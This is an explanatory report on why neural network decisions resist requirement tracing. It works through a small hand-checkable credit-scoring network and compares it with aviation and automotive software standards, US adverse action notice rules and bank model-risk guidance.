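# Why neural network decisions cannot be traced like written code: credit approval and reactions to several hazards at once

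## Written rules and trained networks

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Its behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure called training sets by fitting the program to examples. In ordinary software, a programmer decides what should happen in each case and writes it down. Engineers developed most of their methods for checking software with written programs in mind. They link each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out (requirement tracing), read those lines, and rerun the old tests after a change. Networks now score loan applicants and steer cars, and none of these methods applies to them unchanged.

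### A credit rule in code

Suppose a lender wants to refuse anyone with three or more missed payments, and anyone whose debts exceed one and a half times their yearly income. A programmer could write:

```
if missed_payments >= 3:
    decision = "refuse"
elif debt > 1.5 * yearly_income:
    decision = "refuse"
else:
    decision = "approve"
```

An applicant who owes exactly one year's income and has missed three payments meets the first condition, so the lender refuses. If the applicant complains, staff can point to that condition, look up who asked for it and argue about whether three is the right number. Anyone can also predict that changing the 3 to a 4 would move applicants with exactly three missed payments on to the debt check and leave everyone else's result the same.

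Lenders use rules of this sort. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit research centre drafted with a group of large banks, gives the example of a policy that automatically approves applicants with credit scores of 700 or higher, rejects those below 600 and sends the rest for further analysis. The policy is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the score was produced.

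Lenders have traditionally assessed applicants with a scorecard or a statistical formula called logistic regression. A scorecard awards fixed points for each band of each variable. Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice*, a presentation on the credit bureau Equifax's technology, shows a variable whose four bands earn 0, 40, 60 and 75 points. Statisticians can fit such points to data, so learning from data does not in itself make decisions hard to trace. Each band earns the same points whatever else is true of the applicant, so a reviewer can discuss those points on their own.

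### What training does

To build a network, the lender starts with records of past loans and whether each borrower repaid. Developers choose the network's shape, which is how many intermediate values it has and which numbers feed into which. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, usually start out random. The program scores a past borrower, and a formula called the loss function measures how wrong the score was, given whether the borrower repaid. The training procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats the scoring and adjustment many times over all the loan records, until the developers stop it and freeze the weights.

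Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that the loss function influences the learning but is not part of the final product, and that training changes only the values in memory that the code reads, not the code itself. An auditor can therefore read the source code of a finished credit network, but it consists of instructions to multiply, add and compare with zero. Much the same instructions would serve for a network that recognises pedestrians, because everything specific to lending is in the weights.

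### A network small enough to check by hand

The following invented network has two inputs, the applicant's debt as a multiple of yearly income (x1) and the number of missed payments (x2).

```
h1 = max(0, 2*x1 + x2 - 2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + 2*x2 - 4)
score = 3 - 2*h1 + h2
```

The lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. The intermediate values h1 and h2 are hidden units, and each outputs a weighted sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network has nine weights, counting the constants. They are whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and this example treats them as if training had produced them.

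Applicant A owes one year's income and has missed one payment, so x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. This gives h1 = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The sum inside h2 is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, so h2 = 0. The score is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, and the lender approves. Applicant B also owes one year's income but has missed three payments, so h1 = 3 and h2 = 3. The score is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, and the lender refuses. The written rule above gives the same decision as the network for each applicant.

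Holding debt at one year's income and varying only the missed payments gives this:

| Missed payments | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 (applicant A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 3 (applicant B) | 3 | 3 | 0 | refuse |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | refuse |

While only h1 is above zero, each missed payment lowers the score by 2 points. Once h2 is also above zero, further missed payments don't change the score, because h2 adds exactly as much for each one as h1 subtracts. This change happens at x2 = 1.5, halfway between the first and second missed payments, so the second lowers the score by only 1 point.

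Which hidden units are above zero for a given input is called the activation pattern, and within one pattern the whole network collapses into a simple linear formula:

| Units above zero | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 3 |
| h1 only | 7 − 4·x1 − 2·x2 |
| h1 and h2 | 3 − 3·x1 |

(The remaining combination, h2 alone, cannot occur when debt and missed payments are zero or more.) Missed payments do not appear in the last formula. Someone who owes half a year's income and has missed ten payments scores 1.5, and the lender approves. Under the first line of the written rule, the lender would have refused that person. Nobody asked for this exception, which comes from the way several of the nine weights combine rather than from any single weight.

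There is also no single line an engineer can point to when B complains. The −2 in front of h1 lowers B's score by 6, but the same −2 applies to A. Raising the constant 3 to 3.1 would get B the loan, but it would also approve every other applicant with B's debt, however many payments they had missed, and raise everyone else's score by 0.1. Changing a number in the written rule affected only the applicants that number applied to.

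A single step of training shows how the weights come to be like this. Suppose the file of past loans includes a borrower with A's figures who failed to repay, so that a score of 1 was too high. The procedure works out how sensitive the score is to each weight and moves each weight in proportion, in whichever direction lowers the score. With a proportion of one tenth, the constant 3 becomes 2.9 and the −2 in front of h1 becomes −2.1. Inside h1, the numbers 2, 1 and −2 become 2.2, 1.2 and −1.8. The four weights that belong to h2 stay put, since h2 was zero for this borrower and a small change to them would have made no difference. The borrower's score falls to −0.46. But someone with no debt and two missed payments also drops, from 3 to 1.64, on the strength of a loan to a different person. After many thousands of such steps, each weight carries traces of a great many borrowers and corresponds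 to no decision that anyone took about lending. (Real training takes much smaller steps and usually averages over a batch of loans. The example network keeps its original nine weights from here on.)

Lenders also want models that capture how the effect of one factor depends on another. FinRegLab notes that a recent missed payment on a revolving account may predict default much less well if the borrower rarely uses the account. Modellers can capture some of these interactions by hand, using separate scorecards for different groups of applicants, but most such models have fewer than a dozen groups. A trained network similarly groups applicants by activation pattern, without anyone specifying the boundaries. Two hidden units allow at most four patterns and a hundred allow up to 2^100, although geometry rules out many of them, as it did here.

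### What "transparent" means

People mean different things when they complain that networks are opaque. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three meanings of "transparency" that people tend to conflate.

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The example network passes, and a network with a million weights does not.
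- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Deep learning offers no such general guarantee.

Decomposability is a problem even in the example network. h2 increases with debt and missed payments and adds to the score, so on its own it makes missed payments look like a merit. It makes sense only together with h1, which subtracts from the score at the same time. A programmer could not write a sensible code comment explaining the purpose of h2 alone.

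The third term, "algorithmic transparency", has since changed in meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes its categories partly from Lipton, but uses this term for a model whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights would seem to meet that definition, although a deep network does not meet Lipton's.

Policymakers often use "transparency" to mean disclosure to the people affected or to the public. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes cases ranging from the US requirement that lenders give refused applicants specific reasons to an Idaho measure on opening up the models and data behind pretrial risk assessments. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) note in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that transparency can simply mean releasing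 information as it is, whether or not people can follow it. A refusal letter that listed all nine weights would disclose the entire model to B without helping B understand the decision.

From here on, this report uses "transparency" to mean decomposability and refers to disclosure separately. A model is decomposable if someone can say what each part of it is for. Tracing depends on this, because nobody can usefully link a requirement to a part whose purpose they cannot state.

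Written code does not always pass this test. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network, and Beaudouin and colleagues note that the handwritten rules in early expert systems grew too complex for their users to follow. Still, a reviewer can at least ask why somebody wrote each of those rules, but has nobody to ask about h2.

### The same input gives the same output

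Randomness explains little of this for the networks discussed here. Once its weights are frozen, the example network is a fixed formula, and B scores 0 every time. Banks keep their credit models frozen for this kind of consistency. FinRegLab describes bank underwriting models as static until developers launch an update. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking* in the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, found that none of the 13 banks they spoke to lets a model continue learning after deployment. Chatbots typically pick their words with some deliberate randomness, but none of those banks reported using generative AI for credit scoring.

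The last digits of a score can still vary, because computers round their arithmetic and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. This matters only for someone whose score is almost exactly at the threshold, as B's is. Training also involves chance, in the random starting weights and often in the order of the examples. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore include the random seeds, along with the software and hardware versions, among the things a developer must record to determine which network a training run produces.

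So an investigator can replay a frozen network's decision exactly, as long as someone has kept the weights and the input. The replay shows every multiplication that led to B's zero, but it does not reveal a rule that B broke, because the network does not contain one.

### Credit scoring and driving

In consumer lending, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to default from things like payment history, the share of available credit already in use and the length of the credit record. Neural networks appear to be a minority of these models. In the sample that Singh and colleagues describe, which they warn against generalising from, banks score credit mainly with models built from decision trees and use neural networks mainly to detect fraud. The annex to their article, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), reports that AI credit models mostly support a human decision, though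 banks sometimes automate small retail loans. FinRegLab reports that some lenders do underwrite with neural networks, especially where the data are large and varied. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) describes the company's NeuroDecision product as a neural network restricted so that each variable can move the result in only one direction. Equifax was still promoting it in May 2026, in *How AI is Used in Financial Services* (2026), together with reason codes, the standard phrases that tell an applicant what counted against them. At FICO, the other major US credit-scoring company, Nalborski (2025) set out in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* what a shift from scorecards to neural networks would require, and identified the hidden layer as the part that is very hard to interpret fully.

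A self-driving car turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Networks handle perception (what is nearby and how it is moving) and, increasingly, planning (where the car should go next). Waymo explains in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) that one large model underlies its driving software, its simulator and the system that grades the driving. Components of that model exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. A hand-written interface might pass along a label such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead", which an embedding doesn't contain. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, like Tesla, trains its model end to end, from sensor data to driving output. Yet a Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut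 to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. The two positions are compatible because components can learn together and still remain separate.

A driving network is harder to interpret than a credit model, whose inputs have names such as debt or missed payments. A camera supplies millions of brightness values, none of which means anything to a person on its own. When a cyclist, a braking van and a child at the kerb appear at once, the car's response depends on all those values together, and there may be no written condition for that combination.

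## How requirements are traced to code, and where the chain breaks

Civil aviation has detailed rules for tracing software requirements to the code that implements them. The rules are in DO-178C, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. US and European regulators accept the standard. It sorts software by the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft, from Level A, which has the strictest demands, to Level E, which has none. DO-178C doesn't cover lending, but the lender's written rule is simple enough to show how the method works.

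### The chain for written software

Engineers start from system requirements, which state what a whole piece of equipment must do. They work out the software's share and write it down as high-level requirements. Next they design the software's architecture by dividing it into components, and write low-level requirements for each component. A programmer can turn a low-level requirement into source code "without further information", according to the standard as Aravantinos and Diehl quote it. A compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions, and testers check the result against both the high-level and low-level requirements.

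For the credit rule, the chain could look like this:

| Artefact | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Decline loans that the lender's risk policy rules out |
| High-level requirements | REQ-1: refuse applicants with a poor repayment record. REQ-2: refuse applicants whose debts are too large for their income |
| Low-level requirements | REQ-1.1: refuse at 3 or more missed payments. REQ-2.1: refuse if debt exceeds 1.5 times yearly income |
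| Source code | `if missed_payments >= 3:` and `elif debt > 1.5 * yearly_income:` |
| Tests for REQ-1.1 | With debt at one year's income, 2 missed payments gives "approve" and 3 gives "refuse" |

A trace is a recorded link between two of these artefacts. It can be as simple as the comment `[REQ-1.1]` above the first condition in the code. A reader can follow the links in both directions, from a requirement to its code or from the code to its requirement. The exception is the architecture, which engineers don't have to trace back to a high-level requirement because it is a design decision.

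Less critical software needs less of the chain. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out the reasoning that DO-178C leaves implicit. In their reconstruction, the argument at Level D goes directly from the high-level requirements to the executable program. Low-level requirements first appear at Level C, the next more critical level.

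### What the links are for

Traces expose code that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer had slipped a line into the credit rule to approve anyone who owes less than one year's income. A reviewer would notice that the line traced to no requirement, and the lender would have to delete it or write down why it wanted it. Traces also expose missing code. If no code traces to a requirement, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

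Writing the link also makes an engineer think about why the code is there. Aravantinos and Diehl describe traces as a pragmatic substitute for the proper argument one would like to have. A trace proves nothing by itself, since a careless programmer can put `[REQ-1.1]` above the wrong line, but it gives an assessor a specific claim to check.

Traces also help engineers work out which designs, code and tests a changed requirement affects, and NASA's software handbook recommends them for this. If the lender raises its limit from three missed payments to four, the traces lead to one low-level requirement, one line of code and two tests.

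Engineers may write the code before the requirements, as long as the final set is consistent. Tracing also cannot correct a bad requirement at the top. A lender could trace every line of a foolish credit policy perfectly. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies fundamentally on the system requirements being right.

Carmakers work in a similar way under ISO 26262, their standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. It grades functions from A to D, with D the most demanding, the reverse of aviation's order. Borg (2019), in *Explainability First!*, calls complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and tests the backbone of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. The standard also calls for engineers to inspect the code. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research, held workshops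 with Swedish automotive experts, and concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks.

### Filling the chain for a network

Aravantinos and Diehl asked what plays the role of each classic artefact when developers train a network. The right-hand column applies their answers to the example network.

| Written software | Trained network | In the credit example |
|---|---|---|
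| High-level requirements | The same | Approve applicants who are likely to repay |
| Low-level requirements and architecture | Training data, network architecture and training settings | Past loans, the choice of two inputs and two hidden units, the loss function, the step size |
| Source code | Hand-written code that runs the network, plus the weights | Three lines of arithmetic and nine numbers |
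| High-level tests | Validation and test data | Past loans that the developers kept out of training |
| Low-level tests | None | None |

The data and settings are in the second row because a training program needs them to produce the network, just as a programmer needs low-level requirements to write code. Low-level tests disappear because no low-level requirements remain to test. The high-level tests also change, because a programmer expects written code to pass all of its tests, but nobody expects a network to get every past loan right.

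This mapping is a proposal, and it had a rough reception. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is sound. A programmer who follows REQ-1.1 gets code that refuses at three missed payments, but a developer who supplies a thousand loans that went bad after three missed payments may or may not get a network that does. Another difficulty is that "approve applicants who are likely to repay" applies equally to every loan in the file, so linking all of them to it justifies none in particular. (Aravantinos and Diehl suggest dividing the domain into finer categories, which they call a domain coverage model.)

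A recent aviation project took a different approach, using a network's trained weights as the low-level requirements. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) describe a network from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA that estimates a helicopter's takeoff weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. They assume that the function is at Level C, so they need low-level requirements. These list the value of each network weight, along with a checksum that the onboard computer verifies when it powers up.

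Read literally, this satisfies the standard's definition, because a programmer can write code from "The weight on h2 is 1". But a low-level requirement also has to refine a high-level one, and here the high-level requirements are statistical. Valot and colleagues cannot specify the right output for a given input, so they require the average error to stay below 3% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight. The network achieved 1.9% on 2,110 test samples. That result depends on all the weights together, and nobody can derive any one of them from the 3% limit. The traces from the weights downwards show that the helicopter carries the numbers that training produced, but not why those numbers are right.

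The same project stores the weights separately from the program, as a parameter data item under DO-178C. Engineers can then retrain the network without changing the code or its paperwork, so every trace to the code can stay valid while the network's behaviour changes.

### Could engineers have written the missing requirements?

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the gap comes from the kind of function people give to networks, not from an oversight. Low-level requirements contain everything a programmer needs to write the code. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into such requirements, they could write the code by hand and would not need a network. They use networks where attempts at this breakdown have failed, so the functions they give to networks generally have no low-level requirements. On this view, a different kind of learning program would not close the gap.

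For vision, the argument is convincing. Engineers tried to break the problem down, and Borg and colleagues list some of the pieces they built, such as colour analysis, edge extraction and shape matching. An engineer can write a good requirement for an edge detector, but decades of work did not produce a set of such requirements from which engineers could build a system that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does.

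Credit scoring can be broken down into low-level requirements. A scorecard does this with rules such as "award 40 points for this band", which any programmer could implement. Lenders who choose a network instead give up that traceability in the hope of better predictions.

Aviation has a counterexample too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a function from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced its existing algorithm with a compact neural network because the algorithm needed too much computation. The function only gives advice, so it is at Level D. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the question of low-level requirements doesn't come up at that level. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for the function.

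The helicopter is an intermediate case. Its weight is the sum of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload, and operators already estimate it that way, with a large safety margin. But no onboard sensor measures the total, and no obvious formula calculates it from speed and engine power. Whether a function has low-level requirements can therefore depend on which inputs are available.

So the argument is too strong as a general claim, but the trace still breaks in the cases it doesn't cover. A scorecard's requirements don't trace to the network, which was trained without them and doesn't implement them. An existing breakdown of requirements does provide something to compare the network with. Engineers can run the old altitude algorithm on any flight and check whether the network's output matches. A scorecard is less useful for this, since the lender wants the network's predictions to differ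 wherever the scorecard predicts badly, and a difference alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. Unlike the vision engineer, the lender can keep the scorecard and accept any loss of accuracy.

### Which requirement does the weight on h2 implement?

The score in the example network is 3 − 2·h1 + h2, so the weight on h2 is 1. A reviewer who wants to trace it could try an old programmer's trick, which is to delete the mysterious part and see what changes. Setting the weight to zero leaves 3 − 2·h1. For applicants who owe half a year's income, the results are:

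| Missed payments | Written rule | Network | Network without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | approve | approve (1.5) | approve (1) |
| 3 | refuse | approve (1.5) | refuse (−1) |
| 10 | refuse | approve (1.5) | refuse (−15) |

Working through the activation patterns shows that, in general, the network without h2 approves an applicant only if 4·x1 + 2·x2 is less than 7. With h2, it also approves everyone who owes less than one year's income, however many payments they have missed. This weight has no other effect on the lender's decisions. The stray line a programmer might have slipped into the written rule would have the same effect, which no requirement specifies.

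In written code, the reviewer would now remove the line. Deleting h2 brings the network into agreement with the written rule in the table above, though not for every applicant. Someone with no debt and three missed payments would score 1 and still get the loan. But the lender asked for a network that predicts repayment, not one that follows the written rule. Past borrowers with small debts and bad records may mostly have repaid, in which case the exception is the kind of pattern the lender wanted. Or the file may have contained hardly any such borrowers, and the exception is an accident of fitting everyone else. In written software, a missing requirement is a warning sign because most lines have one. No weight in the network has one, so a reviewer can't use its absence to tell a useful discovery from a mistake.

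A comment describing h2 can also become false when another part of the network changes. Suppose retraining raised the constant in the score from 3 to 4 and changed nothing else. The weight on h2 would still be 1, but h2 would now secure approval for everyone who owes less than one and a third years' income. In the written rule, changing the debt limit does not alter what the 3 in `missed_payments >= 3` means.

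This was the easy case, with two hidden units and named inputs. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) proposed replacing requirement-to-code traces with links from each hidden unit to the conditions that activate it. When they tried this on a network that suggests lane changes on a motorway, existing techniques could only partly explain the network. Researchers have continued to study the insides of networks, but describing when a unit is active still doesn't give a reason for including that unit.

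### Linking weights to training examples

Aravantinos and Diehl reject tracing each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, which for credit approval would be past loans. They note that software could record these links automatically, but argue that a reviewer who doesn't know what a weight is for won't understand its connection to an example either.

The single training step on a borrower with applicant A's figures changed five of the nine weights. After thousands of steps, each loan is linked to many weights and each weight to many loans. These links are of little use as a trace because they hardly narrow the search.

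Shortening the list to the strongest influences doesn't help much. Suppose the software reports that the weight on h2 was influenced most by the record of a borrower with small debts and five missed payments who repaid in full. The reviewer learns something about where the weight came from, but the loan is a record of what one borrower did. The lender never decided based on it that similar people should get credit. Cheng and colleagues treat training data as a new kind of specification, which developers must check for errors and for behaviour they don't want copied. It is an odd specification, though, because the finished network can contradict any single entry.

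A reviewer who wants to know whether the exception for small debts is justified would do better to look up all past borrowers with small debts and many missed payments, count them and see how many repaid. This doesn't require tracing any weight. It is still worth recording which version of the dataset produced which weights, since Aravantinos and Diehl warn that teams easily lose track.

### Where a trace should end

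The aviation committee that is writing a standard for machine learning identified the same gap. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), has the number AIR6988 and is also EUROCAE's *ER-022*. It compares existing aerospace standards with the way developers typically build machine learning systems, in order to establish how and why those standards can't be relied on. In a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee summed up the gap as three contrasts:

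- Conventional engineering starts from knowledge that people write down as requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data.
- People design conventional software for other people to read and audit, whereas humans can't directly understand the complex design of a learned model.
- Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements, whereas they can't directly trace a low-level design that a machine developed to functional needs.

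Bezzecchi and colleagues also cite the statement as saying that gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which the usual methods are worse at predicting and detecting. Traces to source code were one of the ways to catch such behaviour. The committee's standard, ED-324, is meant to address this problem while leaving DO-178C and the other existing standards in place. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee planned in 2025. The first edition will not cover anything above Level C.

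A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so randomness does not explain why its requirements are hard to trace. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore wrong about frozen networks when it argues that trained networks violate traceability's assumption of deterministic behaviour. The paper also quotes a more accurate finding from an earlier aviation study, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The helicopter network, for example, computes its answer by a fixed procedure, but its requirement concerns an average over many flights.

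Borg asks where a trace from a safety requirement should stop when it reaches a neural network. He lists the code that calls the machine learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights and specific training examples, and suspects that assessors may want several of these. A link to the library call confirms that the program runs a network, but every requirement for that network would lead to the same line. Links to the weights and the examples have the defects described above. The model as a whole is the most detailed level at which engineers can still check a requirement such as "average error below 3%". A trace that ends there at least records which network is supposed to meet the requirement and which tests it passed. It can't reveal an unrequested exception inside the network, whereas tracing written code to individual lines might reveal one in a program.

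### The comparison with compilers

A compiler may turn the six lines of the credit rule into dozens of machine instructions. People rarely read such output, yet engineers trust it in aircraft, so nine unexplained weights might seem acceptable too.

A compiler's input is a program that people can read and that specifies what should happen in every case. The line `missed_payments >= 3` covers an applicant with ten missed payments even if the programmer never imagined one. The definition of the programming language fixes what `>=` means, so engineers can check the compiler's translation against it. Rapita Systems, a company that helps aerospace firms verify software, notes that compilers for the language Ada are assessed against the language's specification. This assessment doesn't establish that the machine code is suitable for safety-critical use, so engineers may also trace machine code back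 to source code. Pothon (2012) points out in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that DO-178C added a detailed examination of the compiler's warnings.

Training also has readable inputs, such as the loan file and a loss function that may be a single line, but they don't determine what the network should do with an applicant unlike anyone in the file. If no past borrower combined small debts with ten missed payments, nothing that went into training makes approval or refusal the correct translation. Two runs from different random starting weights can treat that applicant differently, and neither has made the kind of error a faulty compiler makes. Saving the random seed lets a developer reproduce one of the two networks exactly, but doesn't make its decision correct.

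Once training is over, the comparison with compilers works well. The frozen network is a complete formula, and moving it onto an aircraft's computer is a translation that engineers can check. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out how to describe a trained network unambiguously and test whether the installed version preserves its behaviour. Their strictest level requires every output to be identical. In the later helicopter project, engineers used a code generator that had already passed aviation's qualification process, so they didn't test its output line by line. They compared the installed network with the trained one in nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. Eight gave identical results on the test data. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations,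 which changed the rounding, and a stricter compiler setting fixed it. The engineers could recognise this as a fault because the trained weights determined what each output should be, but to judge the weights themselves they had only the average error on the test samples.

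## What lenders must be able to explain

Lenders must tell each rejected applicant why they were refused a loan, and they may also have to satisfy a bank examiner or a court. A model's average error on test samples does little to explain an individual refusal.

### The notice to a refused applicant

The main US law on explaining credit decisions is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Its detailed rules are in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Section 1002.9 requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons for the refusal or explains how to ask for them. The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to send this notice, and an applicant who wasn't given the reasons has 60 days to request them (Cohen, *Lenders that turn down a credit application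 must say so*).

The reasons must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling applicant B "your score was 0" is therefore not enough, although the example network outputs nothing else.

The bureau's official comments on the section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, define the duty more closely:

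- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If a scoring system produced the refusal, they must relate only to factors scored in that system.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The bureau's example is the age of a car.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
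- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" will do, without adding that it was too short.

The example network scores only debt and missed payments, so the lender couldn't tell B that the problem was a short credit history. "Number of missed payments" would be specific enough as a reason. The lender would not have to add that B would also have failed with two missed payments but not with one.

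It is harder to say whether that reason is accurate. B scores no lower than someone with the same debt and two missed payments, but one point lower than someone with one. Whether missed payments were a principal reason therefore depends on whom the lender compares B with. There is no such doubt with the written rule, because B met the condition on missed payments and not the one on debt. Under the comments, a lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that factor.

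For scoring systems, the bureau accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The bureau also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. The two averages can put different factors first, so even with a scorecard, the principal reason depends partly on which average the lender uses. A scorecard awards separate points for each factor, but the network gives B no separate score for missed payments, so the lender first needs a way to divide the total between the inputs.

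The reason a lender gives for refusing credit must be accurate. The ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage applicant with a strong credit score and sufficient income because it couldn't establish that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal answered that this would be inaccurate, and that the notice should refer to the continuation or stability of income.

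Many lenders combine a model with human judgement, and the reasons for a denial must then come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If a lender rejects scores below 600 and refers middling scores to staff, an applicant who scores 590 must get reasons based on the scored factors. If staff turn down an applicant who scored 650, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

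The CFPB used to spell out how these duties apply to complex models. In a 2022 circular, it said lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders using AI can't rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons don't fit the decision. HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I* quotes the bureau's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, as saying there is "no special exemption for artificial intelligence."

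The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The circulars had interpreted the regulation, so the duty didn't depend on them. Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces as of August 2026, still states that ticking the closest reason on the form doesn't satisfy the requirement. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". With the circulars withdrawn, a lender could try arguing that its network is too complex to yield specific reasons, but the official comments give that argument little support because they contain no exception for complex models.

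In April 2026 the bureau changed Regulation B. The regulation had prohibited neutral-looking practices that harmed a protected group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less harmful one could not meet as well. The new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, removes this prohibition, known as disparate impact liability. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The notice provisions did not change. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts left untouched in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The bureau's summary on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to them either.

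The rule does change what a lender may have to justify about a network as a whole. Under the new wording, neutral criteria break the Act only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Nobody chose the weight on h2, so it is hard to infer intent from it. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the choice of inputs or a decision to keep using the network after seeing whom it refused. Adverse action notices don't provide this evidence, because each one covers a single applicant and can't show how refusals are distributed across groups.

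Lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, the law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two lawsuits challenge the changes to Regulation B. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

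States are adding their own notice requirements. Colorado adopted rules in November 2026 that require companies to make disclosures within 30 days of an adverse automated decision and allow consumers to ask for a human review. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that creditors can use their federal notices for these disclosures if the notices also meet the state's requirements. The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

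### What bank examiners look for

Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether a bank could lose money by trusting a bad model than with one applicant's refusal. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on this risk, with SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

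The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes that don't rely on such theories. The guidance would therefore cover the example network but not the lender's written rule, even though the frozen network is just as deterministic as the rule.

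Validating a model includes checking that its design makes sense, which the regulators call conceptual soundness. For some models, that means examining the theory behind them. For others, the regulators accept that interpretability measures or benchmarking against another model may be more practical. These alternatives matter for networks, since no theory of lending implies that the weight on h2 should be 1. Benchmarking the example network against the written rule would reveal its exception for small debts. The bank could then check that exception by comparing predictions with results, as the guidance also recommends. Interpretability measures are harder to rely on, because the guidance sets no test of whether a measure describes the network correctly.

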